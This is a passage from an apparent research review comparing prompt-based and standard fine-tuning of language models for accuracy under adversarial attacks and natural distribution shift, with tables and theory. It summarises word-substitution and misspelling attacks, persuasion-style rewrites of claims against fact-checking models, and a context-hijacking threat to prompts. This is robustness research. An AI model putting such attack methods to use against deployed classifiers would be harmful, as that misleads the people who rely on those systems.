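| Standard fine-tuning | Full dataset | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% |
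| Standard fine-tuning | 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 64 per class | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% |
| PET | 64 per class | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% |
| iPET | 64 per class in each of two samples, plus unlabelled text | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% |

LM-BFF had the largest average relative drop, but only 1.6 points larger than full-data fine-tuning. Nookala and colleagues write that LM-BFF was less robust than full-data fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, but their results table shows this on only three: SST-2, RTE and QQP. On QQP, LM-BFF was the more robust of the two if measured by F1 instead of accuracy. It also had the smaller drop on the other three, QNLI and both MNLI test sets. LM-BFF did worst relative to full-data fine-tuning on SST-2, where it lost 42.4% of its accuracy and full-data fine-tuning lost 30.4%.

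Standard fine-tuning on 64 examples per class had the smallest average drop, partly because it had learned so little. On RTE, a task with two labels, it scored only 56.9% before any attack. LM-BFF was 15 points more accurate than standard fine-tuning on ordinary text, but about equally accurate on AdvGLUE. PET and iPET still led standard fine-tuning by 6 to 7 points on AdvGLUE.

Nookala and colleagues suggest that iPET benefits from seeing more varied text, and that combining several prompts makes PET less sensitive to changes in the input. Their experiment does not isolate either effect, because PET and iPET also differed from LM-BFF in having no solved examples in the input and in training for 250 steps instead of 1,000. PET also used different label words for some tasks, and iPET had a second sample of labelled examples.

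The researchers then varied the number of training examples, using LM-BFF on SST-2 and the first MNLI test set. They conclude that more examples slightly reduce the relative drop on both tasks. Calculating the drop from their accuracy figures gives a less regular pattern:

| Examples per class | SST-2: AdvGLUE accuracy | SST-2: relative drop | MNLI: AdvGLUE accuracy | MNLI: relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
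| 16 | 56.5 | 39.0% | 49.1 | 28.9% |
| 32 | 55.3 | 40.7% | 49.9 | 33.6% |
| 64 | 54.1 | 42.4% | 47.1 | 38.6% |
| 128 | 58.8 | 37.6% | 51.7 | 36.0% |
| 256 | 63.1 | 33.4% | 53.6 | 35.6% |

On both tasks, the drop was largest at 64 examples per class, the number used in the main comparison. On MNLI, the drop was larger with 256 examples than with 16. Adding examples raised accuracy under attack only beyond 64 per class.

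Larger pretrained encoders also had higher accuracy under attack. From the smallest ALBERT (12 million weights) to the largest, AdvGLUE accuracy rose from 34.2% to 54.1% on SST-2 and from 32.9% to 47.1% on MNLI. The relative drop in accuracy shrank from 60.0% to 42.4% on SST-2 but rose slightly on MNLI, from 37.3% to 38.6%, although Nookala and colleagues report that it shrank on both tasks.

Among models of roughly similar size, RoBERTa-large did best under attack (58.8% on SST-2 and 53.5% on MNLI) and BERT-large did worst (29.9% and 35.5%). ALBERT scored 51.6% on the altered MNLI examples in this comparison but 47.1% in the main results, apparently with the same set-up, so differences of a few points on one task are weak evidence.

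Nookala and colleagues conclude that the benefits of prompting under natural shift do not extend to attacks. They urge caution in uses such as hate speech detection, where people may alter their posts to avoid a filter. However, they did not measure natural shift themselves, but compared their results with those of Awadalla and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who used different models and some different tasks. Those differences, as well as the kind of test, could explain the contrast.

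### Fresh attacks on each model

Raman and colleagues mainly used RoBERTa-base, which they trained in two ways on the same full datasets. One version had a new classification head. The other used prompt-based fine-tuning with four templates and chose its answer by averaging the label words' scores across the templates. Unlike PET, this method needs only one trained model.

They ran four adaptive attacks against each model. TextFooler, TextBugger and BertAttack replace words with similar ones, and the fourth introduces misspellings. The word-replacement attacks could change up to 30% of the words in AG News, a set of news articles, and 10% in the other datasets. They measured accuracy on 1,000 test examples and averaged it over three training runs. In the table, the figures for all four attacks are averages of the separate results.

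| Dataset and task | Ordinary text: new head | Ordinary text: prompts | TextFooler: new head | TextFooler: prompts | Four attacks: new head | Four attacks: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 93.6 | 93.9 | 40.2 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 61.3 |
| AG News, topic | 94.5 | 94.3 | 42.9 | 51.5 | 65.2 | 72.1 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 80.6 | 82.0 | 28.2 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| DBPedia, topic | 97.3 | 97.0 | 43.8 | 57.2 | 62.7 | 72.3 |
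| MRPC, paraphrase | 87.9 | 88.4 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 51.1 | 56.9 |

Prompts helped against every attack on every dataset, with an average gain of 8 points on the first three. The two versions were almost equally accurate on ordinary text, so a general improvement at the task cannot explain the difference. Both versions still lost a lot of accuracy under attack. TextFooler roughly halved accuracy on SST-2 and BoolQ even with prompts.

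BERT-base also gained from prompts, by about 6 points on average over the first three datasets. GPT-2 gained too, but its BoolQ result is harder to interpret because its accuracy rose by 8.5 points under TextFooler and by 11.5 on ordinary text. It may simply have learned the task better.

Prompts also did better, by an average of 3.5 points, than several defences based on adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered inputs. Combining prompts with a simple form of adversarial training further raised BoolQ accuracy under TextFooler, to 52.2%, with little loss on ordinary text.

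Prompting also helped with small training sets. Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on samples of 0.05% to 10% of AG News and BoolQ. On AG News, the prompted models were consistently more accurate under attack than models with a new head, and their lead was largest with 5 to 10% of the data. With about 5% of the examples, they were as robust as new-head models trained on the full dataset. On both datasets, prompted models also had higher effective robustness, meaning that they were more accurate under attack than new-head models with the same accuracy on ordinary text.

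A difference in batch size could have affected the main results. Models with a new head trained on 32 examples at a time, while prompted models trained on 8, so the prompted models had four times as many weight updates in each pass through the data. The researchers kept the saved version of each model that was most accurate on ordinary validation data, which limits the effect of training for too long but does not remove the difference in updates.

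### Natural shift in the same study

Raman and colleagues also tested natural shift. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets, then tested each model on all five. Four of the datasets contain film reviews (SST-2, IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Movie Rationales), and the fifth, Amazon Polarity, contains product reviews.

The reported 2-point advantage for prompts comes from averages that include each model's result on its own training source. Without those five ID results, prompted models averaged 89.2% and models with a new head 86.7%, a difference of 2.5 points. Prompted models scored higher in all 20 OOD tests. On ID data the two methods were nearly level, at 91.6% and 91.3%, so accuracy fell by 2.4 points from ID to OOD data with prompts and by 4.6 points with a new head.

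Some of these shifts are very small. Models trained on Rotten Tomatoes scored higher on SST-2 than models trained on SST-2, probably because both sets draw on the same collection of reviews. The differences between prompts and a new head were often larger when film-review models labelled Amazon reviews. For example, models trained on SST-2 scored 92.8% on Amazon reviews with prompts and 89.2% with a new head.

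Using BERT, Liu and colleagues found that prompts stopped helping in sentiment analysis beyond about 130 training examples. With RoBERTa, prompts still helped at 1,000 examples, which fits the difference Waldis and colleagues found between the two models. Averaging over four templates may also have contributed, since Raman and colleagues did not repeat the natural-shift test with only one template.

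In this study, prompts improved robustness to both natural shift and attack, which weakens the case that prompting improves the first but reduces the second. The two experiments used different amounts of training data and shared only one dataset, SST-2, so they do not show how closely the two gains are related.

### The human check

Automatic attacks sometimes change the correct label. To check for this, Raman and colleagues showed graduate students in machine learning 250 BoolQ examples, 167 of which TextFooler had successfully attacked. The students answered each question true or false, reported how confident they were, and judged whether the text had been altered.

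Their accuracy was 85% on unaltered examples and 74% on attacked ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They thought 29% of the attacked examples had been altered, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones. The difference in accuracy is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain, but the attack evidently made some questions harder to answer or changed the right answer.

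Raman and colleagues infer that prompt-based fine-tuning is more robust than its scores suggest, but the same could be true of standard fine-tuning. All the attacked examples that the students checked had fooled a prompted model with adversarial training, and none had fooled a model with a new head. The check therefore casts doubt on the absolute scores, but it doesn't show whether invalid examples favoured either method.

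Human filtering reduces this problem in AdvGLUE, but a model may do well on that fixed set and still be vulnerable to an attack aimed at its own weaknesses.

### Differences that could explain the conflict

The studies differ in at least six ways, and each paper's own experiments address only some of them.

| Difference | Nookala and colleagues | Raman and colleagues | Relevant tests in the two papers |
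|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Static | Adaptive | Neither group used both |
| Templates | One in LM-BFF, four in PET | Four | Prompts still help with one template |
| Solved examples in the input | Only in LM-BFF | None | Neither group isolated their effect |
| Encoder | Mainly ALBERT-xxlarge | Mainly RoBERTa-base | Prompts help RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2, but only Nookala and colleagues used ALBERT |
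| Baseline | Standard fine-tuning on the full dataset or 64 examples per class | Standard fine-tuning on the same data as the prompted model | Prompts still help when both methods have little data |
| Measure | Relative drop | Accuracy under attack | Both measures favour prompts in the main results of Raman and colleagues |

The number of templates explains only part of the gain that Raman and colleagues found. On BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler was 28.2% with a new head, 35.9% with one template and 42.9% with four. On AG News, the figures were 42.9%, 48.6% and 51.4%. The wording of a single template hardly mattered. On BoolQ, a bare blank gave 36.1%, and the meaningless phrase "Ruby emerald" followed by a blank gave 36.8%. Both studies suggest that several templates are more robust than one, but the evidence from Nookala and colleagues is weaker because PET also differs from LM-BFF in other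 ways.

Training set size alone does not explain the conflict either, since prompts helped RoBERTa even on small samples. But Raman and colleagues used four templates in their standard set-up, and they report no test of one template with few examples, the combination closest to LM-BFF.

The choice of baseline matters more. The main claim against LM-BFF rests on comparing a prompted model trained on 64 examples per class with a standard model trained on a full dataset. When both methods had 64 examples per class, LM-BFF matched standard fine-tuning in accuracy under attack, and PET was 6.3 points ahead. PET is also the closest to the method of Raman and colleagues, because it uses four templates and no solved examples. The two studies therefore agree about the accuracy under attack of prompting with several templates, but they leave unsettled why LM-BFF did worse.

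The fine-tuning baselines also had different classification heads. For RoBERTa, Raman and colleagues used a two-layer head whose first layer alone has 589,824 new weights, whereas Nookala and colleagues describe only a softmax classifier. A large, randomly initialised head could make standard fine-tuning look unusually fragile, and Raman and colleagues' further tests indicate that it does. The head cannot be the whole explanation, because their BERT models had a simple one-layer head and still gained from prompts.

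The solved examples in LM-BFF's input are a plausible cause of its weakness. LM-BFF was the only prompted method that used them, and the only one that did not outperform few-shot standard fine-tuning on AdvGLUE. But neither paper tests LM-BFF without them. Although Nookala and colleagues call LM-BFF the "vanilla" form of prompt-based fine-tuning, their study leaves out the plainest form, which has one template and no solved examples.

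The encoder could also matter. Waldis and colleagues found that prompts gave ALBERT and BERT little or no benefit on OOD data, but BERT did benefit from prompts in the attacks by Raman and colleagues. Nookala and colleagues varied the encoder only for LM-BFF, so their results show which encoder works best with LM-BFF, but not whether another encoder would change how LM-BFF compares with standard fine-tuning.

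The most obvious bias from the type of attack would predict the opposite results. AdvGLUE is a static set consisting mostly of examples that fooled models with standard fine-tuning, so it should favour prompted models, whereas an adaptive attack has no such bias. Yet LM-BFF did poorly on AdvGLUE, and prompted models did well under adaptive attacks.

The content of the tests may matter more. About a third of AdvGLUE consists of human-written items or examples with distracting text, while Raman and colleagues tested only changed words and misspellings. A model trained on 64 examples per class may fail some of the human-written items because it has not learned the task well enough. Nookala and colleagues do not report separate results for each type of AdvGLUE example.

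The choice of robustness measure does not affect the ranking in Raman and colleagues' main results, because the two methods performed almost equally well on ordinary text. It affects the ranking far more in the other study, where accuracy on GLUE ranged from 66.2% to 91.7%. On the simple gap, for instance, LM-BFF did slightly better than full-data fine-tuning.

### More recent comparisons

Both studies used models that are small by current standards. Raman and colleagues tested no models with more than one billion parameters, because each of their attacks took about a day on one GPU. More recent work includes much larger models, but it mostly compares fine-tuning with zero-shot prompting.

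Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for both methods. They fine-tuned one version with LoRA and a classification head and only prompted the other. Each version judged whether claims from the FEVER and FEVEROUS datasets were true. In half of the tests, it also received the correct evidence from Wikipedia.

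For the attack, another language model was instructed to rewrite the claims in persuasive language without changing whether they were true or false. Annotators checked claims rewritten with 15 techniques and gave 90% of them their original label. Most of the rest had become too vague to judge.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage. For the random attack, accuracy is averaged over all the rewritten versions. The worst-case attack is adaptive, because the attacker chooses the version of each claim that most misleads the model being tested.

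| Test | Original claims: fine-tuned | Original claims: prompted | Random attack: fine-tuned | Random attack: prompted | Worst-case attack: fine-tuned | Worst-case attack: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, no evidence | 82.8 | 75.3 | 62.3 | 59.9 | 1.0 | 18.2 |
| FEVEROUS, no evidence | 61.7 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 4.4 | 16.7 |
| FEVER, with evidence | 90.3 | 89.3 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 15.3 |
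| FEVEROUS, with evidence | 85.0 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 35.4 | 14.6 |

The fine-tuned model was more accurate in three of the four tests under the random attack, but the prompted model was more accurate in three of the four under the worst-case attack. Which of the two models ranks higher can therefore depend on whether the test is static or adaptive. But the prompted model's wins under the worst-case attack have little practical value, since it still got more than 80% of the claims wrong. On FEVEROUS with evidence, the fine-tuned model was clearly better under both attacks.

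The results without evidence are also less informative on FEVEROUS, where always answering "true" would score 52.9%. Leite and colleagues conclude that the two versions are about equally vulnerable and that the weakness does not come from fine-tuning on these datasets. When evidence was provided, simpler changes such as synonyms and misspellings also affected both versions in broadly similar ways.

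Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 models on AdvGLUE++, a later static set of adversarial examples. They warn that fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model more vulnerable to attack. However, they fine-tuned the models on mathematics and programming, then attacked them on sentiment, duplicate questions and inference. Their results show a possible side effect of fine-tuning for another purpose, but a developer cannot use them to choose between prompting and fine-tuning for the task under attack.

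In-context learning also has weaknesses, although studies of them often don't include a fine-tuned model for comparison. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single character in each question lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems by 5%. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested in-context learning on SST-2 by disturbing the model's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself, and accuracy fell smoothly as the disturbance grew. In a comparison of defences, increasing the model's capacity reduced the risk from attacks more than regularisation, data augmentation or adversarial training, but made the model more expensive to run.

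Prompting also gives an attacker more to target, because the instructions and solved examples are part of the model's input. Someone who can change them may be able to influence the answer without altering the text to be classified. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) concerns a threat of this kind. A model with a standard head has no prompt to alter during use, though an attacker could still interfere with its training data. Neither Nookala and colleagues nor Raman and colleagues let the attacker change the template or the solved examples, so their results may understate the risk for a system that takes either from an untrusted source.

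## Why prompting might preserve robustness

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a prompted model might keep more of its accuracy on OOD data or under attack. Standard fine-tuning adds a new head, which may damage the features (internal computations on the input) that the model learned in pretraining. Prompting instead has the model fill in a blank, which may suit it because it did the same in pretraining. A prompted model may also see less ID data, benefit from the ordinary meaning of the label words, or average its answer over several templates. Raman and colleagues tested four of these explanations on RoBERTa under attack. Much of the other evidence comes from image classifiers.

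### A new head may distort pretrained features

Because a new head starts out random, training has large errors to correct, and it changes the pretrained layers along with the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this harms performance on OOD data. They prove it for a simple model with two linear layers:

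prediction = v · (B x)

The pretrained layer B turns the input x, a list of numbers, into k features, and the head v combines these features into a prediction. The proof assumes that the pretrained features are nearly right for both ID and OOD data, and that the training inputs vary in only some of the possible directions.

An invented example shows the problem. Let x₁ measure praise in words that film reviews use, such as "gripping", and let x₂ measure praise in words that only restaurant reviews use, such as "delicious". The correct rating is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. Pretraining has already given the model a single feature equal to this sum, so the correct head is v = 1. The developer has only film reviews, in which x₂ is always 0.

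If the developer trains only the head, a procedure called linear probing, the model learns v = 1 and rates restaurants correctly too. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 goes differently:

1. Each update to B is a multiple of the training inputs. Since x₂ is 0 in all of them, its weight stays at 0.6.
2. The head v and the weight on x₁, called b, both grow, because raising either one reduces the error. In a network of this kind they are tied together, and v² − b² keeps its initial value of −0.64.
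3. Training stops when v × b = 0.8, which is correct for film reviews. At that point v = 0.74 and b = 1.09.
4. Each unit of restaurant praise now adds 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.44 to the rating instead of 0.6.

The model is perfect on film reviews and underrates every well-reviewed restaurant. Stopping earlier would not help, because v never reaches 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove a minimum OOD error that holds throughout fine-tuning:

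√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [ (c / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

L_OOD is the mean squared error, and φ measures how far the initial head v₀ is from the correct head v\*, with φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the pretrained features respond to directions missing from the training data. σ is the smallest amount by which the OOD data vary in any direction, ‖w\*‖ is the length of the correct overall weights, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. With σ = 1, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.15 for the review example, where the actual error is 0.16.

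In the proof, features for unfamiliar directions never change, so the head must come close to v\* to predict correctly there. But moving the head that far also changes the features for familiar directions, which makes predictions there wrong.

The remedy is to fit the head first and then train the whole model. In the review example, full training would then start from v = 1 with no error left to correct, so nothing would move. Kumar and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, with six ID datasets and ten OOD test sets:

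| Training | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, new random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then whole model | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the head (linear probing) beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The two exceptions, as the theory predicts, were sets whose makers had closely imitated the original data. Full fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were worse. Even with the stopping point chosen by OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

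The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. In one test, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. In the linear model, features for wholly unfamiliar inputs do not move at all, so the effect is much smaller in real networks.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite ranking in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They trained image models on one style of picture, such as sketches or photographs, and tested them on others. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, about 73%, and linear probing the lowest, about 61%. Kumar and colleagues had measured 55.5% for full fine-tuning and 79.7% for linear probing on a version of the same dataset, DomainNet, but they used different pretrained models and only about 20,000 training images. Either difference could matter. These results suggest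 that distortion is possible in fine-tuning but not inevitable.

Raman and colleagues tested the idea on text by changing how RoBERTa-base produced its answer. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack after training on the full dataset. On ordinary BoolQ questions, all the variants scored between 80.6% and 82.4%.

| Where the answer comes from | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer new head | 28.2 | 42.9 |
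| Two-layer new head, final layer fitted first | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| One-layer new head | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| One-layer new head, fitted first | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Pretrained output layer, read at the front marker | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Pretrained output layer, read at a blank, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |

On BoolQ, replacing the two-layer head with a small one helped as much as using a one-template prompt. On AG News, the prompt scored about 2 points higher than the small heads, which is close to the variation between training runs. Most of the weakness of standard fine-tuning in this experiment therefore came from the large, randomly initialized layer.

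However, the results only partly fit the theory of Kumar and colleagues. A one-layer head also starts out random, so fitting it in advance should have helped, but it made almost no difference under TextFooler. The large layer of random weights between the features and the answer seems to have been more of a problem than the head's poor starting point.

Fitting the head first was designed to help with natural shift. In the sentiment experiment on that kind of shift, it did raise average OOD accuracy, but only by about 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for prompts.

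### A prompt may match the pretraining task

RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks. Raman and colleagues propose that prompt-based fine-tuning is more robust because it continues the same task. If so, prompts should give no advantage to a model without pretraining.

This was checked by training a RoBERTa model from random weights. Under TextFooler, the model scored 11.7% on BoolQ with a one-template prompt and 14.8% with a new head. On AG News, it scored 12.2% and 13.4%, respectively. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so prompting's advantage did vanish.

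This confirms that the benefit depends on pretraining, but the distortion argument also implies this, since a model with random weights has no useful features to distort. The variant that uses the pretrained output layer at the front marker is more informative. It adds no new weights, but it does not match the pretraining task, because RoBERTa never had to fill a blank at that position. Under attack, it still did about as well as a prompt with a real blank, so there is little sign that filling a blank matters in itself in that setting.

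The case that prompting preserves robustness is stronger for natural shift. Waldis and colleagues found that prompts helped most with models pretrained only on word prediction. Raman and colleagues also credit the match with pretraining for prompting's 1.7-point lead on the OOD sentiment tests over fine-tuning that fits the classification head first, although averaging over templates could have contributed. They cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning image models with an objective similar to the pretraining one reduced the loss on OOD data.

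### A prompted model may see less ID data

Brown and colleagues originally made this argument about narrow data. It fits Awadalla and colleagues' finding that effective robustness declined as they added training examples.

Models that connect images with text let researchers test the same model with and without ID training. OpenAI's CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images. It classifies a new image without needing labelled images by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", which is the visual counterpart of zero-shot prompting.

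*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a zero-shot CLIP model scored 68.3% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and averaged 58.4% on shifted test sets. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet, it scored 81.7% on ImageNet but averaged 48.1% on four shifted sets. Training only a head gave 79.7% on ImageNet and 58.1% on the shifted sets. One of the four sets, ImageNet-A, contains images that an earlier classifier got wrong, so it is not purely a test of natural shift.

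Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. Pretrained models rose above the baseline trend, peaked, and then fell back towards it. Models trained from scratch never rose far above it. During the decline, ID and OOD accuracy both increased, but OOD accuracy increased by less than the trend would predict for that gain in ID accuracy.

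A comparison of zero-shot models helps identify the cause of CLIP's robustness. An ordinary image classifier, pretrained without captions and tested without a prompt or fine-tuning, had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP. It was tested by matching its original categories to ImageNet's. Both models had broad pretraining and no training on the ID source. CLIP with a trained head had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a close imitation of ImageNet, even though its pretrained features were intact, so feature distortion cannot explain that loss.

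Andreassen and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline:

- They mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data, so that the model would forget less. Its accuracy on the old task fell from 69% to 63% instead of 39%, but it kept no more effective robustness.
- They reused the pretrained output layer by matching the new categories to old ones. This removed the random head and kept the original output format, and again made no significant difference.

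The second result is evidence against both the head and the match with pretraining as explanations. But the OOD test set was CIFAR-10.1, another set that closely resembles the ID data, and Kumar and colleagues would not expect distortion to matter there.

Averaging weights is a more successful remedy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combine the zero-shot weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

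θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Setting α = 0.5 moves every weight halfway back to its pretrained value. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that this raises OOD accuracy without lowering ID accuracy. A fine-tuned model must therefore be close to one that does well on both kinds of data, and some of the OOD loss must come from how far fine-tuning moved the weights. The paper also applies the technique to language models, but to produce more varied solutions to mathematics problems, so it does not test whether averaging protects accuracy when the text comes from a different source.

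Having little ID data does not guarantee robustness. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) trained image models on reduced datasets, some with only one image per class. CLIP was the most robust on ImageNet's shifted versions. But on photographs from wildlife cameras and on tissue scans from different hospitals, a model of the same design pretrained only on ImageNet did better than CLIP, both ID and OOD. It also did better than zero-shot CLIP, which had seen no ID data in those tests.

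Methods that preserve robustness when training data is plentiful also became unreliable when it was scarce. On the tissue scans, fitting the head first and similar methods often helped with the full dataset but failed with about 3,000 or 15,000 images. Averaging CLIP's weights was the exception, since it was the only method that significantly improved the model's robustness on the wildlife photographs with both small and full training sets.

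*Towards Robust Prompts on Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the effect of examples in a prompt. It compares two ways of using five labelled ImageNet images per class with a model whose weights are frozen, and tests them on shifted images such as sketches and artworks. In-context learning used the labelled images most similar to the test image, while prompt learning trained a set of input vectors on all the labelled images.

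Prompt learning was more accurate on shifted images of the same classes, and in-context learning was better on images of new classes. Gu and colleagues suggest that a few retrieved examples cannot convey everything in the labelled set, while the vectors trained in prompt learning overfit to its classes. More exposure to in-distribution data therefore helped when only the image style changed, but hurt when the possible answers changed too.

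Fine-tuning seems to affect robustness to attacks differently from OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues attacked image models throughout fine-tuning by making tiny changes to the pixels. On one dataset, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy approached 90%. In their DomainNet tests, OOD accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute the drop under attack to the model gradually learning cues that predict the label but that an attacker can easily alter.

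If the same happened in text, a model trained briefly would resist attacks better than one trained longer. Nookala and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose when they increased the number of examples from 64 to 256 per class. But they varied the amount of data, not the length of training, so their finding does not directly contradict the image results.

### Label words may carry useful meaning

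Standard fine-tuning adds a new classification head, which has to learn from scratch what each label means. Prompting uses label words such as "great" and "terrible", which the model has already learned in pretraining and which apply to films, restaurants and kettles. If the meanings of these words make the model robust, replacing them with arbitrary words should make it less robust.

Raman and colleagues replaced the label words with unrelated names such as "jack" and "john". Accuracy under TextFooler fell by only about 1 point on both BoolQ and AG News. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn to attach a label to almost any word. Giving each label several related words, however, raised accuracy under TextFooler by about 3 points on each dataset.

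These tests used full training sets and adversarial attacks, so the meaning of the label words could still matter with few examples or under natural shift. In few-shot tests by Gao and colleagues, reversing the label words did lower accuracy on ordinary data. In-context learning depends even more on what the words mean, because no training can override it.

A model can still classify with nonsense labels in its prompt by finding a similar example and copying its label. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that this works only when the underlying task is familiar. They trained a small GPT-2 model on linear functions with many label symbols. It could then use new symbols for linear functions, but not for quadratic ones, even when the right symbol appeared in the prompt. Meaningful labels may therefore help mainly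 by pointing the model to a task it already knows.

### Averaging over templates may hide individual errors

The model makes slightly different errors with each template. If it averages its scores over four templates, an altered word must shift the average, not just one score, to change the prediction.

On BoolQ, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose with each template Raman and colleagues added. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed at about 82%, so the extra templates did not simply make the model better at the task. The pattern was less regular on AG News, where three templates did no better than one.

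Averaging explains nearly half of the total 14.7-point gain from prompts on BoolQ. It is not specific to prompting, since a developer could also average several models with new heads, but Raman and colleagues did not include that comparison. Averaging should also help under natural shift whenever the templates lead to different mistakes.

### What could apply to in-context learning

In-context learning has no training step, so evidence about fine-tuning applies to it only indirectly. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

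| Explanation | Gain on natural shift | Gain under attack | Relevance to in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new head | Yes, if pretraining was good and the shift is large | Plausible, but outside the proof by Kumar and colleagues | Applies, since no features change |
| Match with pretraining | Yes | Yes | Applies, since the model predicts the next word as before |
| Less ID data | Yes, if pretraining covered the new source | Yes, if training teaches the model fragile cues | Applies, since the prompt holds few examples |
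| Meaningful label words | Yes, mainly with few examples | Little after full training | Applies, since no training can replace the meaning |
| Averaging over templates | Some | Yes | Applies only if the developer runs several prompts |

Keeping the pretrained weights unchanged is probably not the main reason for any advantage, since adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning also freeze those weights and brought no extra robustness in the study by Awadalla and colleagues. Models tuned with these methods still trained on many in-distribution examples, which in-context learning avoids, so the amount of in-distribution data is a better candidate, along with the breadth of pretraining.

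Recent theory also points to pretraining. It usually studies small models that learn to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove an upper limit on the error when the test tasks differ from the pretraining tasks:

excess error ≤ 4R · √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2 · (squared error of the ideal predictor)

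R is a limit on the size of the answers, and χ² measures how much the mix of test tasks differs from the mix in pretraining. E measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor for the pretraining mix. A larger model with more pretraining data has a smaller E, which reduces the effect of the shift. The guarantee fails if the test includes tasks that could not occur in pretraining, because χ² is then infinite.

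In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested how varied pretraining tasks must be for models to generalize to new ones. They represented each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on directions like those in training. Above it, they did well on every direction, including the one opposite the fixed direction. The new tasks were still linear, so this does not conflict with the failure Wang and colleagues found on quadratic functions.

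Narrow pretraining can make in-context learning fail badly. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) derives the error of a model whose pretraining inputs always varied in the same way. With a single input whose variance changes from 1 to s, and tasks of unit variance, the formula reduces to:

error = s · (1 − s)^(2L)

If the variance triples, a one-layer model has an error of 12 and a two-layer model an error of 48. Always answering zero would give an error of 3. The proposed solution is to vary the inputs during pretraining so that the model learns a general procedure. Longer prompts can help with some other changes. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds that the effects of a shift in the tasks or in the amount of noise fade as the number of examples in the prompt grows.

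All of these results concern a shift between pretraining and the prompt, whereas the natural-shift experiments on language models tested a shift between the examples in the prompt and the question. Both kinds of text probably appeared in a large language model's pretraining data. If so, the theory gives some reason to expect the model to handle the shift, but the theory does not cover misleading examples in the prompt or an attacker who chooses the input. It also offers a reason why two models given the same prompt can differ so much in robustness, since one may have had far broader pretraining than the other.

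## How the robustness measure and the reference data change the ranking

Studies of prompting and fine-tuning reach different conclusions partly because they combine the same two scores, one on ordinary data and one on harder data, in different ways. Researchers also have to decide which data count as in-distribution, which isn't obvious for a model that gained most of its knowledge in pretraining.

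### Recalculating the published scores

In the attack study by Nookala and colleagues, few-shot standard fine-tuning looks far more robust than LM-BFF when measured by relative drop in accuracy (23.1% against 36.9%), but the two were almost equally accurate under attack (50.9% and 51.3%). Full-data fine-tuning was the most accurate under attack, at 59.3%, although its relative drop was nearly as large as LM-BFF's.

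The relative drop favours weak models because they have little to lose. The MNLI tasks have three labels, so guessing scores about 33.3%. On the first MNLI test set, few-shot standard fine-tuning scored 52.3% before any attack, only 19 points above guessing. LM-BFF scored 76.7%, which is 43 points above. A fairer comparison is the share of this above-chance accuracy that each method loses:

loss above chance = (ID − adversarial) / (ID − chance) × 100

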